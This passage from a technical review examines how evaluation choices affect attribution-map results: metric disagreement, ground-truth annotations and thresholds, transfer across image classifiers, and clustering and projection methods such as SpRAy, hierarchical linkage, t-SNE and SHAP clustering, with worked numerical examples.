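*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that do well on the two curves. This is reasonable if the curves define what a good map is, but they are then no longer an independent check on those maps. Comparisons on these curves also favour the trained method over methods that were not trained for the test.

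### How far metrics disagree

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) examined on a large scale how much the choice of metric matters. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 methods and 20 metrics on images, 3D volumes and point clouds, with 7,560 combinations in all.

Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, or how well a map reflects what the model does. On images, occlusion ranked 2nd of the 17 methods under one of these metrics, 16th under another, 12th under insertion and 15th under deletion. For occlusion and three other methods, the metrics agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases. A team that reports one or two metrics could therefore reach almost any verdict on these methods. Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods under each of many metrics, then reporting the average rank and its spread.

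They also found that rankings mostly carried over across datasets and network architectures, with exceptions for LRP and for Grad-CAM and its relatives. They left out scores that compare maps with masks or boxes because those scores need annotated images.

### Karagoz and colleagues on annotations and thresholds

Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, studied the comparisons that LATEC had omitted. They describe each one by its configuration

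$$\mathcal{C} = (e, g, m, v, \tau)$$

where e is the attribution method, g the form of the ground truth (the annotation that serves as the reference), m the metric, v the soft or hard version, and τ the threshold, which only hard versions need.

They derived four forms of ground truth from each object's mask: the region itself, its boundary, its bounding box, and a small marker at a central point. Their metrics were IoU, the pointing game, the share of attribution inside the ground truth, the share outside it, and the Hausdorff distance. The hard Hausdorff distance is the larger of two distances: from the ground truth to the selected pixel farthest from it, and from the selection to the ground-truth pixel farthest from it. They excluded the share outside from their rankings because it is 1 minus the share inside.

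They compared the shapes of maps from 15 methods and chose four that behaved differently: Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients. For each method, they ranked the four forms of ground truth by average standardised score, once with soft metrics and once with hard metrics applied to the top 10% of pixels. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings, averaged over the methods. This is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order, so 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones.

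| Dataset | Content | Annotated test cases | Soft–hard agreement | Methods whose top ground truth changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D synthetic | Circles, squares, triangles | 140 | 0.67 | 1 of 4 |
| BRISC2025 | Brain MRI slices | 1,000 | 0.42 | 1 of 4 |
| 3D synthetic | Spheres, cubes, pyramids | 210 | 0.42 | 2 of 4 |
| MosMed | Chest CT scans | 50 | −0.17 | 3 of 4 |

On MosMed, the bounding box ranked first and the point last for Guided Grad-CAM with soft metrics, and the order reversed with hard metrics. MosMed had the fewest annotated cases, and its scores were imprecise. When Karagoz and colleagues resampled the scans, the 95% interval for one of Grad-CAM's average scores ran from −0.88 to −0.13.

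These agreement figures show which annotation suits a given method, but not which method scores best. The standardised scores that Karagoz and colleagues publish allow that comparison, because they place each method relative to the other three. On the 3D shapes, Integrated Gradients was above average for all four forms of ground truth with soft metrics and below average for all four with hard ones. On the brain scans, Guided Grad-CAM led for all four forms with soft metrics, and Grad-CAM led for all four with hard ones. Plain gradients led fairly consistently on MosMed, even though its agreement figure was the worst, coming first for all four forms with soft metrics and for three with hard ones.

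For the hard metrics, they also tried ten thresholds, from the top 1% of pixels to all of them. Pointing game scores hardly changed, as expected, because they depend only on the peak. IoU and the share of attribution were moderately sensitive to the threshold, and the Hausdorff distance was the most sensitive, probably because a single stray pixel can determine it. Scores changed more for diffuse maps than for compact ones, and more on real or 3D data than on the 2D shapes.

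Under their measure of stability, a score is stable once it comes close to its value with all pixels selected. This is a weakness because every map has the same IoU at that point, equal to the object's share of the image. For Grad-CAM on the 2D shapes, the IoU became stable only with 90% or more of the pixels selected, where the map makes little difference to the score. The sensitivity results are more useful because they cover the whole range of thresholds.

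Karagoz and colleagues recommend reporting soft and hard scores together and showing how the hard scores vary with the threshold. They also recommend matching the metric to the shape of the map, for example using IoU for compact maps and the share of attribution for diffuse ones. Matching the metric this way may describe each method fairly, but it leaves readers without a common score for comparing methods whose maps differ in shape.

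### One protocol on eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* keeps the configuration fixed and varies the network. It covers 13 attribution methods and 8 image classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs throughout. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and the other seven classifiers are transformers or close relatives, which use a mechanism called attention to pass information between parts of an image. Two methods work on only one network, so the main comparisons use at most the other eleven.

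The convolutional network's ranking of the methods did not carry over reliably to other networks. Under the pointing game, with the object's bounding box as the target, the average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35. Grad-CAM hit the box in 98% of images on ResNet-50 but in only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute. A randomly chosen point would hit the box in 61% of images, because the average box covers more than half of the image.

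With such a large target, the pointing game saturates: many methods score close to the maximum, and a perfect score proves only that the peak never left a big central rectangle. The researchers therefore also computed the share of attribution inside a pixel-level mask, for which a random map scores 0.18. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image:

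| Network | Pointing game: Grad-CAM | Pointing game: VarGrad | Share in mask: Grad-CAM | Share in mask: VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
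| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

In the three cases where Grad-CAM scores perfectly in the pointing game, its maps place only 51% to 60% of their attribution on the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* concludes that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance is largely an artefact of the pointing game. The table supports this for how high Grad-CAM scores, but less so for how it ranks against other methods. VarGrad matches or beats Grad-CAM on four networks under the pointing game and on five under the pixel-level mask, so the better metric changes the comparison on only one network.

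Saturation may also have lowered the correlation of 0.35. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98, so a few photographs could change their order. But saturation doesn't fully explain the poor transfer, because the published averages for the six methods with pixel-level scores give a rank correlation of about −0.1 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

This benchmark conflicts less with LATEC, where rankings mostly carried over, than the headline results suggest. For LATEC, Klein and colleagues used three image architectures, none with EfficientViT's form of attention, and measured faithfulness, robustness and complexity instead of location. They also found that results for Grad-CAM and its relatives depended on the architecture.

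### What a fixed scaling discards

*Does Explainability Transfer?* applies absolute values and min-max scaling to every map. This consistency is an advantage, but the procedure doesn't affect every method in the same way.

Taking absolute values makes evidence against the class count as evidence for it. If an Integrated Gradients map has a score of 4 on the object and −5 on the background, the pointing game records a miss after absolute values are taken, although the strongest positive evidence was on the object. A Grad-CAM map is unaffected because Grad-CAM has already removed the negative values. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, described earlier, used absolute values for gradient maps but kept the signs for other methods.

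The loss of signs may also help explain why faithfulness correlation could not separate the methods in this benchmark, where its averages all fell between −0.072 and 0.085. The metric removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the sum of their scores predicts the change in the output. If a set contains scores of 3 and −3, the signed sum correctly predicts little change, while the absolute values add up to 6. The benchmark also used 20 random sets per image instead of the software's default of 100, which makes the results noisier.

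Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value, which can greatly change the share of attribution inside the mask. Suppose two of ten pixels lie in the mask and score 6, while the other eight score 4. The share is 12/44, or 27%. After min-max scaling, the 6s become 1 and the 4s become 0, so the share is 100%. The effect is small when the lowest value is already near zero, as it usually is in gradient maps after taking absolute values. It could be large for RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages those random masks, weighted by the model's output, so hardly any pixel scores near zero. The researchers computed the pixel-level share only for gradient methods and the Grad-CAM family, so this problem probably didn't affect their table.

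Even a fixed protocol leaves some choices open. The benchmark measures how much a slight change to the image alters the map. For Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, the average was 1.94 in the main experiment. It was 0.27 in a rerun on 100 images, which used a network, method and metric with the same names but a different implementation and target layer.

### Overlap compared with chance

A raw overlap score means little without the score that an uninformative map would get. Han and Kim (2026) examined this in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, for models that estimate from heart ultrasound videos how much blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They divided each frame into a 7 × 7 grid, selected the cells above the 70th percentile, and computed the share of those cells inside an expert's tracing of the ventricle.

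Researchers usually take the ventricle's share of the image area as the chance level. Han and Kim instead scored random maps with the same procedure as real ones, which gave chance levels of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the grid. This method is most useful when the random maps have the same spatial biases as real ones, such as highlighting the centre more often. If the highlighted cells are chosen uniformly at random, the average score will equal the area share.

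They then tested whether the models used the ventricle at all. They filled it with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan, did the same to a control region of equal size, and compared how much the prediction moved:

| Model and patients | Overlap, as a multiple of chance | Effect of replacing the ventricle, as a multiple of the control | Cases where neither the ventricle nor the map's own region mattered |
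|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE (transformer), adults | 3.55 | 2.0 | 62% |
| R(2+1)D (convolutional), adults | 4.20 | 6.0 | 13% |
| R(2+1)D, children | 4.71 | 3.4 | 17% |

For adults, the two models' overlap scores differ by 18%, while their dependence on the ventricle differs by a factor of three. R(2+1)D had a higher overlap in children than in adults but depended less on the ventricle. In the 62% of VideoMAE cases where neither replacement changed the prediction, the maps still overlapped the ventricle at 3.39 times chance. A map can evidently highlight the relevant anatomy when the model's prediction doesn't depend on it.

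The contrast between 18% and a factor of three is limited evidence, because the two ratios need not be proportional. The overlap scores can also reflect the attribution method as well as the model, since R(2+1)D was paired with Grad-CAM and VideoMAE with an attention-based method. Han and Kim have better evidence from individual cases. They measured how often a case where the model depended strongly on the ventricle had a higher overlap than one where it didn't, which would be 50% by chance. The rate was 52% for VideoMAE and 67% for R(2+1)D.

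The result of the replacement test can also depend on how many frames are altered. Replacing the ventricle only in the two frames that experts had traced changed VideoMAE's prediction no more than replacing the control region did. The ventricle was still visible in the other 30 frames. From this result alone, researchers would have concluded that the model does not use the ventricle.

Han and Kim argue that deletion and insertion curves can't replace their test, because the curves rank pixels by the map being evaluated. This is only partly right, since the curves do measure the model's response, and a map with a meaningless pixel order would usually score badly. But the curves don't directly test a region that the researcher chose independently of the map, such as the ventricle.

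### When the order survives a different map

Some comparisons hold up better. As described earlier, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* scored people's clicks against maps from two attribution methods, and the order of the six models stayed broadly the same. The original maps came from RISE and the replacements from HSIC, which measures the statistical dependence between parts of the image and a learned feature's response. The full results show which models moved:

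| Model | Score with RISE | Rank | Score with HSIC | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 1 | 0.738 | 1 |
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 2 | 0.692 | 4 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 3 | 0.722 | 3 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 4 | 0.724 | 2 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 5 | 0.578 | 6 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 6 | 0.649 | 5 |

The study's main claim is that ViT-B, trained on labelled images, is easier for people to interpret than four newer models of similar size. ViT-B ranks first with either method, so the claim holds, but its lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 0.064 to 0.014. The smaller ViT-S, also trained on labelled images, falls from ranking above all four newer models to ranking below two of them.

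Part of the drop in the scores could come from the scoring formula. It gives 0.5 to a click on a pixel with the map's average value, and the study treats this as chance. If p is the share of pixels below the clicked value and p_μ the share below the average, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

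A random click scores 0.25 on average if it lands below p_μ and 0.75 if it lands above, so its expected score is 0.75 − 0.5p_μ. The expected score is 0.5 if half the pixels lie below the map's average, but 0.35 if 80% do, as in a map with a few strong peaks. RISE and HSIC maps may differ in the share of pixels below the average, so identical clicks could score lower under HSIC even if both methods put their peaks in the same place.

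## Clustering and two-dimensional projections of maps

The metrics above score maps one at a time, but researchers also want to know which patterns recur across thousands of maps. To find these patterns, they sort the maps into clusters of similar maps and look at a few examples from each. A cluster can point to a strategy the model uses on many inputs, a concept it has learned, or a shortcut, which is a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to the task. Researchers face a similar problem when they group learned features into supernodes in diagrams of a language model's computation.

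Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). SpRAy clusters LRP maps. They applied it to a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model, and found four clusters among its maps for horse photographs. The model relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of riding in another, and on a source tag in the remaining two. The tag was a line of text that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Pasting it onto a photograph of a car changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

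The test scores did not reveal this. The classifier's average precision on horses was 80.5%, close to the 81.6% of a neural network that relied on the horse and rider. SpRAy also found a shortcut in that network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps by eye. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make photographs square, because the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue.

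The number of clusters can differ from the number of strategies, though. Two of the four horse clusters show the same reliance on the tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape photographs. SpRAy compares maps position by position, so the same cue in a different position can look like a different strategy.

### SpRAy step by step

Each step leaves something for the researcher to decide:

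| Step | What happens | Free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the maps | LRP scores every input of interest | LRP rules, output, layer |
| Normalise | The maps get a common scale | Scaling method, treatment of signs |
| Shrink | Neighbouring scores merge into a coarser grid | Grid size, pooling method |
| Build a graph | Each map gets links to its most similar neighbours | Distance measure, number of neighbours, width of the similarity function |
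| Cluster the graph | Each map gets a few coordinates, which a standard algorithm then clusters | Number of coordinates, algorithm |
| Choose the number of clusters | The researcher looks for a gap in a list of eigenvalues | Size of gap that counts, or another criterion |

Shrinking the maps speeds up the analysis and makes it less sensitive to small shifts. Suppose two maps each have a single bright pixel. At full resolution, the Euclidean distance between the maps is the same whether those pixels are adjacent or in opposite corners. If the researcher first merges neighbouring pixels, two adjacent bright pixels may fall in the same cell, which reduces the distance to zero. Merging also removes small details.

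Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe one common way to build the graph. If maps h_i and h_j are not among each other's nearest neighbours, their similarity is zero. Otherwise it is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With S for the table of similarities and D for a diagonal matrix holding each map's total similarity to the others, the next step computes the graph Laplacian

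$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

and its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors supply the coordinates for the final clustering. If the graph consists of k separate pieces, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. If the pieces are only loosely connected, k eigenvalues are small and the next one is clearly larger. That jump is called the eigengap.

If maps A and B are identical, maps C and D are identical, and the similarity between the pairs is 0.05, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1.91 and 1.91. The largest jump comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two clusters. Doubling σ raises the similarity between the pairs to 0.47, and the eigenvalues become 0, 0.97, 1.51 and 1.51. The largest jump now comes after the first, which suggests a single cluster, although the maps haven't changed.

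*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders et al., 2019) notes that the researchers in the original SpRAy paper read the number of clusters off the eigenvalues by hand. Anders and colleagues do the same when there are few classes to examine, but for many classes they rank the clusterings by how well straight boundaries separate the clusters. They also allow Euclidean distance or SSIM as the distance measure, and any of four algorithms for the final clustering. Two papers that both report "SpRAy" may therefore share little beyond the general plan.

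CoRelAy, the software that Anders and colleagues wrote for such analyses, at least makes the settings explicit. Their example code uses eight eigenvalues and runs k-means for every number of clusters from 2 to 19. The caption incorrectly gives the upper limit as 20, a small error that readers can detect only because the code is included.

The number of clusters matters more when researchers attach a meaning to cluster size. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) applied SpRAy to many maps of one image of trousers. The network has a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set, and each draw of the weights gives a different map. The paper sorts the maps into seven clusters and suggests treating the share of maps in each cluster as the strength of a strategy. If a different setting splits a cluster in half, the strategy appears half as strong.

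Delzer and Bender used SpRAy for the harder task of labelling which training images contain a misleading cue, so that other methods can correct the model. They report that it works poorly when the features are complex or one group of images is very rare. Rare groups matter here because they include the images without the usual shortcut, which show whether a model depends on it.

### The same maps with and without a projection

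In *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020) ran several versions of SpRAy on a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. They worried that shrinking the maps would erase the fine structures that dermatologists look for, so in some runs they replaced this step with Isomap, a projection that links each item to its neighbours and is designed to preserve distances measured along those links.

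They kept the random seed, the preprocessing and the number of clusters (four) the same throughout. They also clustered the images themselves for comparison:

| What they clustered | With shrinking | With Isomap |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | Two main clusters, plus clusters of 14 and 4 | Four clusters of similar size |
| Images | One main cluster, plus clusters of 10 and 1, and one empty | Four clusters, mostly by colour |

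A reader would conclude from the first version that the network has two common strategies and two rare ones, but from the second that it has four strategies, all about equally common. The even sizes don't make the second version more accurate, because the researchers had set the number of clusters to four, and images with black frames, a suspected shortcut, appeared in all four Isomap clusters. Mikołajczyk and colleagues compared the results by eye and did not measure how many maps changed groups.

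Their own method applies Isomap to both the maps and the images and clusters the combined result. One cluster contained mostly images with black frames, and another contained light-coloured lesions, often with a ruler in view. The clusters suggested that both objects might affect the network, but not how much, so the researchers added each object to other images. A black frame switched 197 of 884 benign lesions to "malignant", whereas a ruler moved the prediction by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average.

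### What counts as a cluster

Clustering algorithms work from different ideas of what a cluster is:

| Algorithm | What it treats as a cluster | What the user sets |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Items closer to one average than to any other | Number of clusters, starting points |
| Hierarchical | A branch of a tree made by repeatedly merging the closest groups | Distance, linkage, where to cut the tree |
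| Spectral | Part of a graph with strong links inside it and weak links to the rest | Similarity function, number of clusters |
| Density-based | A crowded region with sparser space around it | Radius and minimum count (DBSCAN) or minimum cluster size (HDBSCAN) |

k-means puts every item in a cluster, so a handful of unusual maps can vanish into a large group. It also favours compact, rounded clusters. Spectral clustering can follow a curved one. Density-based methods can leave isolated items unassigned, which helps when they are errors but not when they are the only examples of a rare shortcut.

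In hierarchical clustering, the linkage defines the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses the closest pair of members, one from each group, and complete linkage uses the farthest pair. Suppose six maps place 0, 1, 4, 8, 9 and 14% of their attribution on a source tag, and a researcher wants two groups. Both linkages begin by merging 0 with 1 and 8 with 9, then add 4 to the first pair. After that they part:

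| Possible next merge | Single-linkage distance | Complete-linkage distance |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 4} with {8, 9} | 4 | 9 |
| {8, 9} with {14} | 5 | 6 |

Single linkage ends with the clusters {0, 1, 4, 8, 9} and {14}, while complete linkage ends with {0, 1, 4} and {8, 9, 14}. The single-linkage result suggests a common strategy with one exception, whereas the complete-linkage result suggests that half of the maps show more reliance on the tag than the rest do.

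The best k-means solution matches complete linkage here. DBSCAN with a radius of 3 and a minimum of two items finds the clusters {0, 1, 4} and {8, 9} and leaves 14 out. With a radius of 4, it joins the first five items into one cluster.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, used k-means because spectral, hierarchical and density-based clustering needed too much computation for a large vision transformer. They clustered a network's activations in several layers and described each image by the sequence of clusters it passed through. As a test, they trained a small network on images of cats that usually had a red patch and dogs that usually had a blue one. Its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54% when they randomised the patch colours, so it had learned to rely on the patch.

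Three sequences of clusters covered 9,997 of 10,000 images. One consisted almost entirely of images with blue patches, another of images with red patches, and the third had mixed colours and about as many cats as dogs. Kroeger and Bindschaedler used two clusters in each of the first three layers but three in the last, because trying different numbers had revealed a third group there. They could recognise that group because they had planted the shortcut themselves, an advantage that researchers looking for an unknown shortcut don't have.

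### The adjusted Rand index and how far clusterings agree

The names of clusters are arbitrary, so a comparison of two clusterings has to look at pairs of items. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) does this and corrects for chance. Let T be the number of pairs that share a cluster in both clusterings, P the number that share one in the first, and Q the number that share one in the second. With n items,

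$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{T - E}{\tfrac12 (P + Q) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{PQ}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where E is the value of T expected by chance for clusters of the same sizes. The ARI is 1 for identical clusterings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and negative if they agree less than chance would predict.

The six maps form 15 pairs. Single linkage groups 10 of them together (P), complete linkage groups 6 (Q), and 4 are grouped together by both (T). E is therefore 60/15 = 4, which equals T, so the ARI is 0. The two linkages treat 7 of the 15 pairs alike, no more than expected by chance for groups of these sizes.

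Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured agreement between clusterings on a much larger scale. Their datasets had between 88 samples (ceramics) and 13,611 (dry beans), and between 4 features (measurements of iris flowers) and 13,244 (gene activity in tumours). They perturbed each dataset by drawing random subsets or adding noise, and averaged the results over 100 repeats.

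Most pairs of clustering methods had an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of around 0.5 on the same data, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even k-means and k-means++, which differ only in how they pick their starting points, reached just 0.812. Single linkage agreed poorly with every other method and was the least consistent across random subsets of the data. k-means++ and spectral clustering with a Gaussian similarity were the most consistent on average, but the most consistent method varied by dataset.

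Gan and colleagues found clustering much more stable overall than rankings of feature importance, though the comparison is loose because the two tasks use different measures. Stable clusters can also be wrong. When the team projected a breast cancer dataset to fewer dimensions and clustered the result, no method produced clusters related to the known classes, yet the clusters were moderately consistent.

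A neural network trained to compress the data kept the same nearest neighbours for each item more reliably than any other projection, but clusters computed from its output were the least consistent. A study could therefore call it the most or least stable projection, depending on the measure.

Gan and colleagues clustered tables of data, not attribution maps. The algorithms may work better or worse on maps, which have many more dimensions than most of these datasets but lose some of their variation when they are shrunk and normalised before clustering.

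### Clustered heatmaps and their defaults

A clustered heatmap shows many explanations at once. Each row might be an input and each column an input feature, with the colour of a cell giving the feature's score. The software hierarchically clusters the rows and columns separately, then reorders both so that similar ones tend to sit together. This makes blocks of colour stand out, and a tree in the margin shows how the clusters were merged. The heatmap plot in the shap package orders inputs this way by default, using the similarity of their SHAP values.

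The documentation and code of three widely used functions show how much the defaults vary:

| Function | Distance | Linkage | Scaling by default | When scaling happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clustermap in seaborn (Python) | Euclidean | Average | None | Before clustering |
| heatmap in base R | Euclidean | Complete | Each row | After clustering |
| pheatmap (R) | Euclidean | Complete | None | Before clustering |

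Average linkage uses the mean distance between members of the two groups. In Python, SciPy's general clustering function defaults to single linkage, and scikit-learn's defaults to Ward linkage, which makes the merge that least increases the spread within clusters. A paper that reports only "hierarchical clustering with default settings" omits the linkage method, and changing that method changed how the six maps were split.

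The three heatmap functions share a default distance, but it may not suit the data. Gan and colleagues list the distance that performed best for each dataset and linkage. With complete linkage, Euclidean distance performed best on 3 of 14 datasets, while Canberra distance, which divides each difference by the size of the values, performed best on 8.

The timing of the scaling can change which rows belong together. Suppose three inputs have these scores for three features:

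| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

On the raw scores, A is 2.8 from C and 33.7 from B, so base R's function joins A with C in the tree. It then scales each row to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for display, which makes A and B identical in colour and reverses the colours of C. The figure therefore pairs two rows with opposite patterns. With row scaling turned on, seaborn and pheatmap scale the rows before clustering them, so A joins B at a distance of zero.

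Scaling rows either before or after clustering can make sense. Clustering raw scores groups inputs by how strong the evidence was and where it came from, while clustering scaled rows ignores strength. But readers who see only "row-scaled" in a caption can't tell whether the tree was built from raw or scaled scores.

Even when the settings are known, readers can't assume that neighbouring rows are similar. The software can flip the two branches at any merge without changing the tree, so a tree with 20 rows has 2¹⁹, or 524,288, valid orders. Two rows may be adjacent because they are similar or because they happen to lie at the facing edges of two dissimilar branches. Readers need the merge heights to tell which, but authors often crop the tree to save space.

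### Why distances in a t-SNE plot can mislead

Many studies show their clusters as a scatter plot in which each dot is one map. These plots are usually made with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep each map near its original neighbours. In SpRAy the plot is an optional last step for inspection, but readers often use it to judge how distinct the model's strategies are.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that they can't do this reliably. The reason lies in the first step of t-SNE, which converts the distance d_ij between items i and j into a share:

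$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width σ_i depends on a user setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each item should have. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels. The shares therefore stay the same, and since t-SNE uses nothing else about the data, the possible plots stay the same too.

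The clusters, however, can become almost meaningless. The silhouette score compares an item's average distance a to its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

If all distances within two clusters are 1 and all distances between them are 3, every item has a silhouette of 0.67, which indicates clear separation. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76, and the silhouette falls to 0.004. t-SNE can still draw the same two separate groups, even though every item is now nearly the same distance from every other.

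Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE plot with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with any silhouette between 0 and 1. The result holds for every perplexity, so the common advice to try several values wouldn't reveal how strongly the data is clustered. They also built an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, with far weaker clusters but a practically indistinguishable t-SNE plot.

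Conversely, they produced very different plots from sets of 200 points whose squared distances differed by at most 1%. In another experiment, a plot that had shown two clear clusters no longer did after they added a single point at the centre of the data.

Despite these results, t-SNE plots can still be useful. Earlier proofs established that t-SNE separates clusters that are well separated in the data, and the impostor dataset keeps every item's neighbours in the same order. A t-SNE plot can therefore be a fair guide to which maps are most alike while giving no reliable idea of how different the groups are. The plots are worse at showing outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and they found that distant outliers often end up inside ordinary clusters, so a researcher looking for one very odd map could easily miss it.

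SpRAy can hide weak separation before t-SNE begins. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* feeds t-SNE or UMAP the coordinates from the spectral step instead of the maps. In the earlier example with four maps, the second eigenvector gives A and B one value and C and D the opposite value, whether the similarity between the pairs is 0.05 or 0.47, so a plot of that coordinate looks the same in both cases. The eigenvalue should be reported next to the plot because it rises from 0.18 to 0.97 between the two cases.

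### Clusters of SHAP values with a known answer

Researchers can test a clustering procedure by planting groups in artificial data and checking whether it finds them. In *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, Lin and Fukuyama (2025) generated 1,500 points with ten features each and assigned them to three classes, with some randomness. Points mostly went to class 1 if the first two features were both positive, to class 2 if both were negative, and to class 3 if their signs differed. Points could therefore reach class 3 in two ways, depending on which of the two features was positive. The other eight features had only small effects.

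A UMAP plot of the raw data showed no groups. Lin and Fukuyama then trained XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and computed its SHAP values. HDBSCAN sorted those values into four clusters, one for class 1, one for class 2, and one for each of the two routes to class 3. The class labels alone don't distinguish the two routes, so clustering the explanations added information.

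A finer setting split one of the four clusters in two, based on a feature with much less influence. Lin and Fukuyama take this as a sign of stability because the main pattern survived. The feature does have a small effect, so the fifth cluster isn't exactly an error. But a paper that reported only the finer setting would have shown five subgroups, although the design had four.

Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, repeated the simulation with a single decision tree (89% accuracy), XGBoost (94%) and a neural network (96%). The same four main groups appeared in the SHAP values of all three. This is encouraging for comparing studies, because the models work quite differently.

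The evidence for this agreement is limited because Lin and Fukuyama ran HDBSCAN on only one model's SHAP values and used the resulting labels to colour the plots for all three. They judged the match by eye and did not cluster each model's values separately or compute an ARI. The decision tree also produced many tiny clusters around the main four, which a separate HDBSCAN run on its values might have counted. The text says the labels came from the neural network, but a figure caption says they came from XGBoost.

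On real data, the three models agreed much less. With handwritten digits, XGBoost's SHAP values clustered by digit. The neural network was more accurate, at 98%, but its SHAP values separated only 5, 7, 8 and 9 and left the other digits in one large group. Lin and Fukuyama explain that the network recognises strokes wherever they occur, while SHAP scores each pixel separately, so the same stroke in two places produces different lists of scores. The source tags in portrait and landscape photographs may have formed separate clusters for a similar reason.

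On records of people tested for Alzheimer's disease, XGBoost's values formed numerous subgroups, while the neural network's showed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's. Part of this difference may come from the data. XGBoost can handle missing entries and used 2,422 patients, but the neural network needed complete records and had only 737.

Tree-based models can also create clusters where the data have none. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and a tree predicts 1 above zero and 0 below it. Every SHAP value is then either +0.5 or −0.5, which gives two perfectly tight clusters. These clusters correctly describe the model, but no gap in the data separates the two groups. Lin and Fukuyama recommend XGBoost for finding subgroups because its SHAP values cluster well, but the same property makes it easier to mistake steps in the model's predictions for types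 of patient. They suggest that two clusters of Alzheimer's patients might benefit from different treatments, but the evidence so far is only that XGBoost weighted two cognitive tests differently in each cluster.

Simulated data can show whether a procedure recovers a certain kind of structure and at which settings it fails, but they can't show that clusters in real data are genuine. This simulation was a favourable case, because the planted groups were large, strongly separated and similar in size, whereas Delzer and Bender had trouble with very rare groups. Its features were also independent, so the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP would make no difference. It would be useful to run the same procedure on simulated data with no subgroups, to measure how often it reports some anyway.

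For real data, researchers need evidence from outside the clustering to check the clusters. Mikołajczyk and colleagues got this evidence by adding frames and rulers to images. *Explainable AI Insights Into EEG Classification and Its Alignment to Neural Correlates* clusters the relevance maps of networks that classify brain recordings, then compares the clusters with standard neuroscience analyses, such as maps of signal strength across the scalp. If two studies find different clusters, such evidence gives researchers a basis for comparison that doesn't depend on the linkage or the random seed.

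## Activation displays, patching maps and circuits in language models

Researchers draw language model heatmaps over text instead of photographs, and often show the model's internal parts as well as its input. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or word pieces, and predicts the next one. To show what a learned feature responds to, researchers run sample passages through the model and colour each token by the feature's activation on that token.

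### Colour limits for text

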